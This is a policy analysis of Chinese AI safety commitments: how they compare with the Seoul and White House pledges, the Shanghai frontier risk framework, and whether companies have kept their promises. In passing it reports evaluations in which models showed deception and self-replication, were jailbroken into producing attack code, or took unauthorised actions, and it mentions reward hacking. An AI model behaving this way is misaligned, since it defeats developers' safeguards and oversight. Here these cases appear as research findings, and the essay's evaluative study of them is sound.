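Even if we were certain which version appeared first, we could not infer much about the intended audience from the order. Chinese officials draft in Chinese even when writing for foreigners, and they need time to approve a translation. We would therefore expect the Chinese text to appear a few hours or days before the English whether the issuer was mainly addressing people at home or abroad. An English text that appears first is more unusual and more informative, as with CnAISDA's website.

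The plan then circulated both abroad and at home, and neither publicity effort was obviously greater. On 30 July, the day China sent the plan to the United Nations, the Chinese consulate in Düsseldorf posted the English text. Chinese readers could find the whole plan on Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the state-run Global Times.

### What a count of the coverage would need

Nobody appears to have systematically counted how much coverage these documents received in China and abroad. Singer and colleagues surveyed hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents to reconstruct the history of CnAISDA, but did not publish a count. The comparisons above therefore rest on individual examples, which a critic could choose to suit either side.

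A useful count would start with a list of documents, outlets and dates fixed before anyone looked at the results. Researchers would have to search for every name of each document or body. A search for "China AI Safety and Development Association" would miss Fu Ying's article, which uses "network" instead of "association", and a search for the Chinese name would also find the anonymous website that used it in 2024. Researchers would also need to group reprints, so that the three appearances of the IT Home article did not count as three decisions to cover the pledge.

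The researchers would also need to separate the issuer's own publicity from press coverage. Foreign reporters may ignore a document that a ministry worked hard to promote, or write at length about one it published only for officials at home. To learn about intent, the researchers would have to look at press releases, translations, invitations to reporters and briefings for embassies, and some of that evidence is not public.

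The count would also need a comparison with ordinary documents from the same issuer, which could reverse the conclusion. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company pledge received 60 articles in Chinese and 20 in English. Taken alone, that ratio of 3 to 1 would suggest a mainly domestic document. If the ratio for CAICT's routine reports were 18 to 1, the pledge would have received six times as much English coverage relative to Chinese coverage as usual, which would suggest a foreign audience.

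The researchers should also record the content of each article, because a pledge could get equal coverage in both languages while foreigners read about catastrophic risks and Chinese readers read only about industrial growth. That difference would matter more than the number of articles.

### What leaders tell officials at home

If Chinese leaders talked about AI risks only to reassure foreigners, they would have little reason to raise them with their own officials. The table lists party leaders' main statements on AI risks since 2024, as described by Singer and colleagues and in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the 2026 World AI Conference.

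| Date | Statement | Main audience | Content on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting of the party's Central Committee | Officials throughout the country | Sets the goal of a system for supervising AI safety |
| April 2025 | Study session of the Politburo, the party's top leaders | Leaders, and officials who read the summary | "Unprecedented risks and challenges"; calls for monitoring, warning and emergency response |
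| January 2026 | Politburo study session on future technologies | Leaders, and officials who read the summary | Xi warns of loss of control over future technologies in general |
| July 2026 | Xi at a national science and technology conference | Chinese scientists and officials | More attention to AI safety than before |
| 16 July 2026 | Essay in the party's leading theory journal, *Qiushi* | Party officials | Humans should keep their judgement and power in the age of AI |
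| 17 July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | Foreign leaders and the Chinese public | Xi warns of loss of control over AI specifically |

The first five had mainly Chinese audiences. The Third Plenum decision is especially hard to explain as a message to foreigners, because the party used it to set out economic and social policy for the next five years, and AI safety was one goal among many. The party placed AI safety alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cyberattacks. A senior official from Jiangsu province then wrote in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, that China should research "frontier safety technology" and ways to keep large general-purpose models safe and controllable.

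However, the decision did not specify which AI risks the new system should deal with. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations", which are not the main concerns of people worried about catastrophic AI. The Jiangsu official's article came closer to those concerns, but it is unclear how far it reflected the national leadership's views.

Some of the leaders' wording appeared first in domestic texts and later in foreign ones. In April 2025 the Politburo described the risks and challenges of AI as "unprecedented", and the same English phrase appeared three months later in the preamble of the Action Plan. The Politburo had also called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi repeated almost the same list to foreign leaders in July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official English summary, *President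 Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026). The diplomats and speechwriters seem to have reused wording that the party had already approved when they addressed foreign audiences.

This order counts against the idea that leaders invented the warnings for foreign use, but it does not show that the concern began in China. Singer and colleagues think the internationally connected experts behind CnAISDA may have influenced the Politburo. If so, foreign ideas could have reached the party's own documents before diplomats repeated them abroad.

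Chinese diplomats used more dramatic language than the party did. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations said that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse", and in January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke at Davos of a possible "Pandora's Box". The party's texts for officials mostly discuss monitoring systems and regulation. The contrast is probably partly due to the occasion, since speakers at Davos try to be memorable and party documents are meant to guide administrators. But a foreigner who heard only the diplomats could easily overestimate how alarmed the leadership was.

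Foreign readers may be getting a selective picture. MIRI's memo lists twelve pieces of evidence that China is willing to cooperate on AI, including speeches at the UN, statements at summits and open letters that Chinese scientists signed alongside foreigners. It omits what Chinese officials told the party about AI's risks in the Third Plenum decision and the Politburo sessions, so someone relying on the list might wrongly conclude that officials discuss these risks only with foreigners.

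### Could the party texts be signals too?

The main objection is that foreign specialists also read party texts closely, and Chinese officials know this. If foreigners trust domestic texts more than diplomatic ones, officials have a reason to put a reassuring message in a domestic text. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, points out that outsiders have seen only summaries of Xi's speeches at Politburo study sessions. The leadership decides what those summaries contain.

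That strategy would cause problems within China, though, because officials and companies there also act on these texts. Samm Sacks of the American think tank New America, who attended the 2026 conference, says the speakers' careful language serves as policy guidance that companies interpret and may benefit from following. If leaders did not mean their warnings, local governments could end up funding safety research and companies could delay products for no reason. Leaders could still accept a few vague sentences with little effect on what officials and companies do. The repeated instructions to build monitoring and emergency systems are therefore stronger evidence that leaders mean their warnings than general remarks about risk are.

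Arcesati writes that in his July 2026 speech Xi was "addressing both the nation and the world". Foreign heads of state were in the hall, and CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), an edition of the state television programme Topics in Focus, explained the speech to viewers at home. Xi had also discussed AI safety a few days earlier at the national science and technology conference, so he did not raise the subject only with foreigners.

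The translation of the speech does not suggest that "loss of control" was mainly a phrase for foreigners either. Xi used the Chinese term, 失控 (*shikong*), and in the full English text he says that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". But the phrase is missing from the foreign ministry's shorter English summary, published on the day of the speech. An official trying to impress foreign AI scientists would probably have kept it. The omission is only weak evidence, though, because the summary still includes the statement that AI should always remain "under human control".

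Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, gives more weight to foreign readers. Lu writes that leaders used to leave safety until near the end of their remarks or mention it briefly along with other subjects. As Chinese models approach the best American ones, China's leaders have more reason to show that they share the concerns of people abroad, particularly in countries where Chinese companies hope to sell AI. Lu also gives a domestic reason for the change. When Chinese models were further behind, officials saw their dangers as distant. Both reasons would have become stronger at the same time, so we cannot tell from the timing of the shift which mattered more.

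### What leaders mean by "control"

Even if leaders are sincere with both audiences, Chinese officials and foreign scientists may understand the same words differently. Many foreign researchers use "loss of control" for a system that pursues its own goals and resists correction, and "alignment" for the work of making a system's goals match human intentions. Arcesati cautions that neither Xi's speech nor other policy signals clearly show that Chinese leaders are worried about alignment in this sense.

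The older term 可控 (*kekong*), "controllable", has appeared in Chinese AI policy for years. Arcesati notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology over foreign technology. One official could therefore call a system "controllable" because it runs on Chinese chips, and another because it never produces forbidden political content. Neither use addresses a foreign scientist's worry that a system might disobey its developers.

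*Shikong* is a more specific term. Arcesati thinks it is probably best understood as the risk of AI systems misbehaving, and knows of no earlier occasion when Xi applied it specifically to AI. In January he was talking about future technologies as a whole. In the July speech he also distinguished between "inherent" risks (内生) and "secondary" ones (衍生), which Arcesati reads as a possible sign of concern about flaws in the models themselves. That would bring his view closer to that of foreign researchers, but he drew the distinction briefly and did not explain it.

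The *Qiushi* essay published the day before suggests a wider idea of control. In Arcesati's reading, if the essay reflects the party's thinking, the party is concerned with preserving human judgement and power as people come to rely on AI. People could lose this kind of control even if every system did what its developers intended, for example if they relied on AI for so many decisions that they stopped thinking for themselves. Much of the Western debate, by contrast, is about superintelligence that could threaten human existence.

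Chinese experts have raised this wider concern with foreigners too. Two days after the essay appeared, CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting with foreign guests, where Andrew Yao named three main risks from advanced AI: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion", presumably the weakening of people's ability to think.

The party texts are therefore fairly strong evidence that Chinese leaders did not take up AI safety only for foreign audiences, but much weaker evidence that they share the particular fears of Western safety researchers. The government's next steps should help clarify this. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Arcesati will watch whether speeches like Xi's lead to more technical safety research or only to tighter regulation of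 the industry. More research on how to keep AI systems from resisting human correction would suggest that officials understand "loss of control" in roughly the way foreign researchers do, while rules mainly about forbidden content would suggest that they still mean something else.

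## Does the content come from Seoul or from Chinese rules?

The content comes from both, in a mix that varies by clause. CAICT very probably took the 2024 Commitments' promises on testing, public information and research from Western pledges, while those on data and infrastructure fit its own earlier work better. But a borrowed phrase can mean something different in practice. A company may promise to "red-team" its models, a term familiar from Seoul, and keep that promise by testing them with questions that Chinese regulators require.

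### The two pledges side by side

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies affirm eight existing good practices and make eight numbered commitments on severe risks. Both sets apply only to frontier models. The China AI Industry Alliance's pledge has six promises, which cover AI models in general, with special attention to large ones.

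| Subject | Seoul Commitments | 2024 Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" | Red-teaming before each release or update, with a focus on reasoning, decisions and use in industry, education, health care, finance and law |
| Responsibility | Assigned roles and sufficient resources | A named leader and a specialist safety team |
| Transparency | Public reports on abilities, limits, and suitable and unsuitable uses | Clear information on abilities, suitable fields and limits |
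| Research | Risks to society from frontier models | Bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots |
| Benefits | Help with "the world's greatest challenges" | Help with "the most pressing challenges faced by society" |
| Thresholds | Intolerable risks defined in advance; no development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep a model below them | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no stated consequence |
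| Outside scrutiny | Incentives for outsiders to report flaws; an account of outsiders' part in assessing risks | General acceptance of oversight by "all stakeholders" |
| Security | Protection of unreleased models from hackers and insiders | Protection of training data, users' data, hardware and software |
| Open-source releases | No separate clause | "Appropriate safety measures" |

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an enemy or a dishonest user and trying to make it do something its developer wants to prevent. With a chatbot, testers might disguise a request for a poison recipe as a scene in a novel, or spread it over several harmless-looking questions. The developer then tries to fix the weaknesses they find. Two companies can both red-team a model and test for entirely different dangers.

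The pledges differ most on thresholds, and CAICT knew about the stronger version. In a Chinese-language report on AI risk published in the same month as the pledge, CAICT described both the Seoul thresholds and the promise to stop. It also advised companies to consider delaying or cancelling a deployment if they could not quickly reduce a serious risk. CAICT was therefore willing to recommend stopping, but it left such a promise out of the pledge that companies signed. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that its crackdown on technology companies was over. That is plausible, but without earlier drafts we cannot tell whether the companies, CAICT or the ministry objected.

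Both pledges cover security, but the signatories promise to protect different things. The Seoul signatories promised to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Chinese companies promise to keep training data free of tampering, users' data private, and hardware and software safe from intruders. Some of them, including DeepSeek, give away the weights of their main models, so theft worries them less and a clause on open-source releases is more useful to them. CAICT's December report also sorts technical risks into data, algorithms, software and infrastructure, a division close to the Chinese pledge's. Independent development best explains these clauses.

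### The case for borrowing

The Chinese commitments appeared seven months after those from Seoul, and Singer takes their similar wording as a sign that Seoul directly inspired them. Elmgren and colleagues also write that the Chinese commitments closely mirror the Seoul ones. Concordia AI is more cautious and mentions similarities only in transparency and basic safety research.

The dates show only that copying was possible. The wording is better evidence, although the two English texts share only short phrases and no complete sentence. CAICT's translators could also have created some of the resemblance by choosing English terms that foreigners knew. But CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which kept the testing promise from the first version, uses the Chinese term 红队测试, literally "red-team test", so the translators did not introduce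 that term. Specialists in many countries were using it by 2024, however, so CAICT could have learned it elsewhere than from the Seoul text.

The order of the promises is stronger evidence. The Seoul list of good practices starts with red-teaming, followed by security, public reporting, research and help with the world's challenges, with a few other items in between. The second to sixth Chinese promises cover the same five subjects in the same order. If every order were equally likely, the odds of a chance match would be 1 in 120. A chance match is more likely than that, because research and benefits to society are natural subjects to end on, and because anyone who compares two texts after reading them can choose the subjects that match. The order is still moderate evidence of copying.

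CAICT may instead have copied from an American text. The eight good practices in the Seoul text repeat, almost word for word and in the same order, the eight promises in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). One of the few changes is in the last promise, where "society's greatest challenges" became "the world's greatest challenges". The Chinese companies promise to help with 社会面临的挑战, "challenges facing society", which is closer to the White House version. The shared word "society" is weak evidence because it is so common, but CAICT's December report discusses both sets of commitments, so its staff knew both. Either source would support the borrowing explanation, but if CAICT copied the White House list, the resemblance would be weaker evidence that it was thinking of the AI summits.

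The best evidence for borrowing is what CAICT did next, because it doesn't depend on interpreting similar phrases. According to Concordia AI, when CAICT asked the signatories how they were carrying out the pledge, it encouraged them to share their methods of evaluating risk and referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These are the American companies' rules for measuring dangerous abilities in their models and deciding what precautions to take. CAICT thus presented foreign frameworks to Chinese companies as practical examples.

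### What Chinese companies may mean by red-teaming

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, thinks that Singer and others have mistaken shared words for shared concerns, and calls the result an "imagined convergence". Colville points to a national standard for chatbots and similar services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). TC260 proposed and manages the standard, which took effect in November 2025 and grew out of a TC260 document from February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit.

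According to Colville, ten of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 Commitments contributed to the standard. The list of drafters gives the same number if we count sister companies such as Alibaba Cloud, or eleven if we also count a sister company of China Telecom's AI business. Zhipu AI and Tencent are not on the list.

Under the standard, a developer has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk and update it at least once a month. The first eight types are violations of "core socialist values", beginning with incitement to subvert state power and including separatism, harm to the national image, pornography and false information. The other 23 are nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations such as unfair competition, seven violations of personal rights such as defamation, and two kinds of faulty answer in sensitive services such as medical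 information.

To test a model, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. Two other banks test when the model refuses. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and culture, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse every question about China.

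The 31 risks do not include biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI or loss of human control. Companies that made the White House commitments promised to give significant attention to weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves, as well as to bias and discrimination. The Chinese and American lists overlap mainly on discrimination.

Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek replied with statements about the government's support for ethnic cultures and named no programmes. Alibaba's model suggested some but also praised the government's work. These answers fit the content rules, but one question put to three models is a small test. It also doesn't show if the companies test whether their models would help with weapons.

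The link between the standard and the pledge is Colville's inference, since "red-teaming" does not appear in the English translation of the standard by the research centre CSET. The inference is reasonable because the standard defines the questions in the bank as ones that can make a model produce risky outputs, and red-teamers look for such questions too. But a company that helped draft the standard may still mean something different by "red-teaming" in the pledge. A developer has to pass the content tests to operate legally in China, but it can also run other tests.

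CAICT's own definition of red teaming is more direct evidence, because CAICT drafted the pledge. In its December report, a red team imitates real attackers, looking for weaknesses in hardware, software and data as well as in the model, and for hidden triggers that make the model misbehave. A "blue team" defends the system. This goes well beyond a bank of questions about forbidden content, but it resembles a cybersecurity exercise more than a search for the "severe and novel threats" of the Seoul text. The alliance's AI Safety Benchmark is similarly mixed, with more than 500,000 test inputs on content and more than 80 templates for prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards.

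Singer and Colville can both be largely right, because Singer's argument is mainly about where the promises came from and Colville's is about what they mean. CAICT seems to have adopted a foreign method and left the companies to decide which dangers to test for. The standard is strong evidence that political content comes first in the tests Chinese law requires, but much weaker evidence that the signatories meant only those tests when they promised to red-team their models.

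### An older Chinese pledge

The form of the 2024 Commitments has a Chinese precedent. The same alliance, AIIA, published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline for comment in May 2019, four years before the Bletchley summit. New America's English translation has eighteen articles. Companies, universities and research institutes would promise to keep AI systems safe and controllable "throughout their lifecycle", explain how their systems make decisions, protect personal data and continue research on potential risks. They would also ensure that humans could promptly take over a system to avoid harm from losing control of it.

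Several passages in the 2024 Commitments that could seem borrowed from the Seoul text have older Chinese counterparts. The signatories promise to manage risks throughout the "life cycle" of AI, a phrase that appears in both the Seoul text and the 2019 draft. They also accept oversight by all parts of society, much as the 2019 signatories would have accepted "society's supervision".

CAICT added the seventh promise in 2025. Its second half, on education, skills and the "intelligence divide", probably comes more from the alliance's own tradition than from the foreign guests in Shanghai, because the 2019 draft already covered public education, retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI and a narrower "intelligence gap". The draft is a weaker model for the first half, on international dialogue, because it called only in general terms for exchange across borders.

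The 2019 draft does not account for everything in the later pledge. It contains nothing on red-teaming, tests tied to a model's release or specialist safety teams. Its article on open source encourages companies to share more, whereas the 2024 signatories promise to take precautions when they share. The draft may also have been influenced by foreign texts, since ethics codes with similar principles on fairness and transparency were common around the world by 2019. AIIA most likely reused a form it already knew and filled part of it with newer foreign practices.

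### The Shanghai framework

Borrowing is easiest to demonstrate in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025. One of the foreign texts it drew on was Anthropic's scaling policy, which the laboratory had acknowledged seven months earlier. The laboratory's *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed a "yellow line", a level of ability at which a model needs stricter testing, and said this would complement and extend existing frameworks such as Anthropic's. We have no such documented link between the company pledge and a foreign text.

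The framework divides risks into misuse, accidents, loss of control and effects on society as a whole. Within these categories, it sets "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. Developers can release models below the yellow line, in the green zone, with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone they have to strengthen safeguards and restrict access, and in the red zone they have to suspend development or deployment. The suspension requirement is the kind of stopping rule that Seoul signatories accepted and CAICT left out of its pledge. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes one red line for models that make it easier to obtain and spread harmful biological agents. The tests for it include WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two sets of biology questions from American research groups.

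Shanghai AI Lab published its own evaluations together with the framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of 18 models from Chinese, American and French developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The tests covered seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, deception by the model, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Elmgren and colleagues note that Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on several risks of this kind.

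No model crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception and self-replication, but no model crossed it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most were also in it for biological and chemical weapons. They did not assign a zone for collusion because they thought this risk depends on more than a model's abilities.

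The laboratory ran some of its tests with Inspect, a free program from Britain's AI Safety Institute that suits tasks in which a model uses tools and works through several steps. Its main platform for measuring general abilities was OpenCompass, a Chinese program. The use of Inspect is weak evidence that the laboratory wanted to impress foreigners, since a laboratory that wanted a good free tool would have made the same choice. It does show that the laboratory borrowed working methods too, which it could have avoided by publishing the document without running the tests if it had wanted only the appearance of a Western framework.

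The framework also contains Chinese additions. The "45° law" in the title of the 2024 paper is the laboratory's own slogan for the idea that safety and ability should advance at the same rate, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph. The tests for collusion, in which several AI agents work together to defraud people, are less common in Western companies' frameworks.

Chinese organisations have since adapted the borrowed parts to local needs. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) apply the red and yellow lines from the second version of the Shanghai framework to models whose weights anyone can download. They argue that developers should set more cautious limits before release, because a developer cannot withdraw such a model or monitor its use. The paper is a joint project of Concordia AI and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI), and cites both international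 scientific reports and TC260's advice to open-source developers. The 2024 Commitments had only the phrase "appropriate safety measures" on this subject, and a Chinese company has now helped to specify what such measures could be. By this stage it makes little sense to classify the whole document as either borrowed or independently developed.

### Foreign vocabulary as a signal

An issuer trying to reach foreign specialists would have good reason to use terms like "red-teaming" or "red lines", because those readers can then compare the Chinese document with ones they already know. But an issuer that simply found a foreign framework useful would use the same terms. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of documents meant for foreigners contained this vocabulary, along with 60% of those meant for use at home. The likelihood ratio would be only 1.3 to 1, so a reader who initially saw a 20%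 chance that a document was meant as a signal to foreigners would raise that to 25% after finding these terms in it.

A more informative test is whether Chinese bodies use the foreign material when addressing Chinese readers. CAICT did so when it recommended American companies' frameworks to the signatories and when it explained red teams to Chinese companies in a Chinese report. Both cases suggest borrowing for practical use at home, though CAICT may also have wanted to be understood abroad.

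The Shanghai framework probably had both aims from the start. The laboratory published its evaluations in English and rated Chinese and American models on the same scale. The framework's seven dangers don't include politically forbidden content, which comes first in the national standard's list. The laboratory's researchers may have left it out to please foreign scientists, or because they were interested in catastrophic risks and knew that other rules already covered content.

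Borrowed vocabulary can also mislead foreign readers unintentionally. A reader who knows red-teaming from the Seoul or White House commitments will tend to assume that the Chinese signatories promised to test whether their models could help with weapons or lead to loss of control. But neither version of the pledge lists the dangers that red teams should look for.

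## Have the companies done what they promised?

As far as outsiders can tell, the companies have partly done what they promised. Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) have dedicated safety teams, and in August 2026 Z.ai delayed the public release of a powerful model to test it further. But Chinese companies publish little about how they look for dangerous abilities in their models, and there is hardly any public evidence of whether most signatories of the 2024 Commitments have kept them.

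Critics sometimes accuse companies of breaking promises they never made. Of the Chinese companies, only the three that signed the Seoul Commitments (Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI) promised to publish a safety framework, which explains what dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed only the Chinese pledge, which contains no such promise, so although their lack of a published framework is a weakness, it doesn't break a commitment.

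### The dispute over DeepSeek and the second round

In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul Commitments had fulfilled them, and that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round of Chinese commitments, the 2025 Commitments Framework. A reader called the article highly misleading, commenting that the Framework was a follow-up work plan no company had signed yet, and that DeepSeek and others had disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the first round.

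DeepSeek's absence from the launch of the 2025 text means little, because none of the bodies that launched it is a company. The preamble names CnAISDA's members as the bodies launching the text, and CAICT released it with representatives of a university, a laboratory and another think tank. CAICT and the industry alliance also opened a website about the pledge, where Concordia AI still found all 17 original signatories listed, including DeepSeek.

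However, "work plan" is a poor description of a text of seven promises. It is also unclear whether the companies that signed in 2024 have accepted CAICT's 2025 additions on misuse in "frontier fields" and on international cooperation. The website covered only the six promises of the first version.

The disclosures contain little. In July CAICT published brief summaries of 43 common practices it had been collecting since March, about seven for each promise. Concordia AI called them "relatively generic" and found no detailed information on individual companies. The list shows the kinds of measures the signatories report, but nobody can use it to check what DeepSeek does. CAICT may have received much more than it published, in which case officials could hold the companies to their promises, but foreigners and the Chinese public could not.

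The reader did not answer the criticism about Seoul, and DeepSeek's disclosures are not relevant to it, because DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments. Reports on Z.ai conflict. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, listed Z.ai's framework as published and partly carried out. In July 2026 the institute reported that Z.ai had no published framework and urged the company to publish one. The later report is probably right, since it agrees with Elmgren and colleagues. For the earlier one, the institute may have relied on Z.ai's own description of its policies, as it did for some other companies in the same table.

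### Safety teams

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the most detailed comparison of individual companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey, up to 3 June 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

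The Index has two important limits as a test of the Chinese pledge. It covers only three Chinese companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai), so it has no grades for Tencent, Huawei, Baidu or the other signatories. Of those three, only Z.ai answered the survey, and the institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't disclose good ones.

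The experts gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly higher marks for having dedicated safety teams. At Alibaba, one team works on the Qwen models and another handles security across the company. DeepSeek received no such credit. It may still have a safety team, but the Index's researchers found no public sign of one that impressed the experts.

Setting up a team is also one of the easier promises to keep, and a team can exist without having much power. The Index found no clear governance structure at Z.ai, so outsiders don't know whether its safety staff can stop a release.

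A department's name can be equally uninformative. In August 2026 TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described a new top-level unit at the owner of TikTok, led by a former TikTok executive who had overseen platform responsibility. The unit grew out of a data team founded in 2023. TechNode lists its tasks as finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. Good data can make a model safer, but none of these tasks involves testing a finished model for dangerous abilities. The department may do safety work that has not been reported, or it may do less than its name implies.

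### Testing before release

All three Chinese companies received an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for abilities such as cyberattack and self-replication. The institute found that they offered "little to no substance to assess". It judged only the public record, so the companies may run tests that they do not publish.

CAICT's tests provide some evidence of how the companies' models behave. In November 2025, CAICT published its full assessment of 15 open-source coding models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Nine were from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT rated two of the models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable".

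The individual results were worse than the overall ratings suggest. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced prompts to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. The models resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

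The results show that whatever testing the companies did had not produced strong safeguards against this kind of misuse. They do not show that the companies broke their promise to test. The pledge never requires a signatory to withhold a model, so a company could test one, discover that it writes attack code and release it anyway. Some of the 15 models may also be older than the pledge.

DeepSeek's weaknesses were public when it signed. The Carnegie Endowment noted in January 2025 that an earlier DeepSeek model was easy to jailbreak (talk into ignoring its safeguards) and had reportedly given someone a recipe for methamphetamine.

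CAICT has kept most of its results anonymous, so a customer who reads that two coding models are high risk cannot find out which ones to avoid, and the companies face little public pressure to fix them. By contrast, when Britain's AI Security Institute reported a similar finding in August 2026, of 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in controlled tests, it named Anthropic and OpenAI as the developers of the underlying models. Dong (2026) discusses that report in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong works at CISS, Fu Ying's think tank, so the title's call for proof comes from within the Chinese institutions that promote AI safety abroad.

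CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise the results of its 2026 test round, so that round may produce more public information. But companies had to register to take part, so one that expected a bad result could stay away.

The tests have also varied in scope. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT's published results in 2025 covered only coding models and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). ChinAI noted that all 15 models in one hallucination test had a rate above 10%. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the expanded benchmark.

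### Disclosure of limits and risks

The Index gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D for sharing information and DeepSeek a D-. None of the three publishes a specification of how its models should behave or its system prompts, which are the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral also publish neither.

The Chinese pledge requires less than the Index does. Signatories promised clear information on their models' capabilities, suitable uses and limits, and a short list in a model's documentation might satisfy that wording. A company could therefore keep its promise and still get a low grade from the Index.

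The experts judged Alibaba more open than its Chinese competitors about its models' tendency to act against the wishes of their developers or users. They also credited the company with properly handling an incident in which one of its systems took actions without permission. This openness is some evidence of sincerity, because a company interested only in its image would have little reason to publish such information.

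Z.ai's record is more mixed. The institute calls it more transparent than its Chinese peers. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a model called Ox Alpha became popular on several platforms before Z.ai confirmed it was the developer. An anonymous release is hard to reconcile with a promise to inform the public about a model's limits and risks, unless Z.ai regarded the release as a test.

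### Research on frontier misuse

The promise on research is the hardest to check, because the signatories did not commit to a budget, a number of papers or a list of dangers. Chinese research on AI safety has grown. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of a visit by an American podcast host, cites Concordia AI's database, in which Chinese output rose from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. But universities and state laboratories produce much of this kind of research, so the total doesn't show how much the signatories contributed.

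A few examples of safety research come from the companies themselves, including Z.ai's joint paper with Concordia AI on open-weight models. In October 2026, Concordia AI also reported on DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. DeepSeek's work concerns reliability and control rather than misuse, but it fits the wider promise to study frontier safety.

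The Index's experts gave all three Chinese companies an F for their plans for the most extreme risks, and the institute described leaving such risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". The government's advisers have not pressed the companies very hard on this. In its November 2025 report, CAICT gave loss of control over human-level AI a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger severe but unlikely in the near term.

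### Staged releases and other changes in 2026

Z.ai's handling of its GLM-5.3 model is the clearest case of a signatory doing what it promised. The company warned on 14 August 2026 that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.ai therefore planned to hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It worked with selected security partners during that time and published the model's scores on two tests of hacking ability. The 2024 Commitments include testing before release and precautions for open-source models, and Z.ai's plan covered both.

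A delay puts a company at a disadvantage in a fast-moving market, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a signature. But a two-week delay is only a small disadvantage. The announcement was also good advertising, since it presented a Chinese model as almost as capable as the best American ones.

Chinese officials may also have been part of the intended audience. In early July they had met AI companies to discuss restricting exports of advanced models, possibly including those with downloadable weights, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). Five weeks later, a company that wanted to keep giving away its weights had good reason to appear careful to those officials. China had introduced new export controls on AI by late October, although Concordia AI did not expect them to end open-weight releases.

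Z.ai's delay gives less protection than the limits some American companies use. OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using their models most capable of hacking. Z.ai's restrictions are temporary, so two weeks of testing would help only if the company used the time to fix the safeguards in a way users could not easily undo, or if its partners repaired the flaws the model could exploit.

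In October Concordia AI reported that the start-up Moonshot AI had also acted on hacking, by placing new limits on offensive cyber use of its Kimi models. Thirteen Chinese companies signed new commitments on the safety of AI agents in early February 2026, although CAICT's disclosures on the original pledge had given outsiders little information about individual companies.

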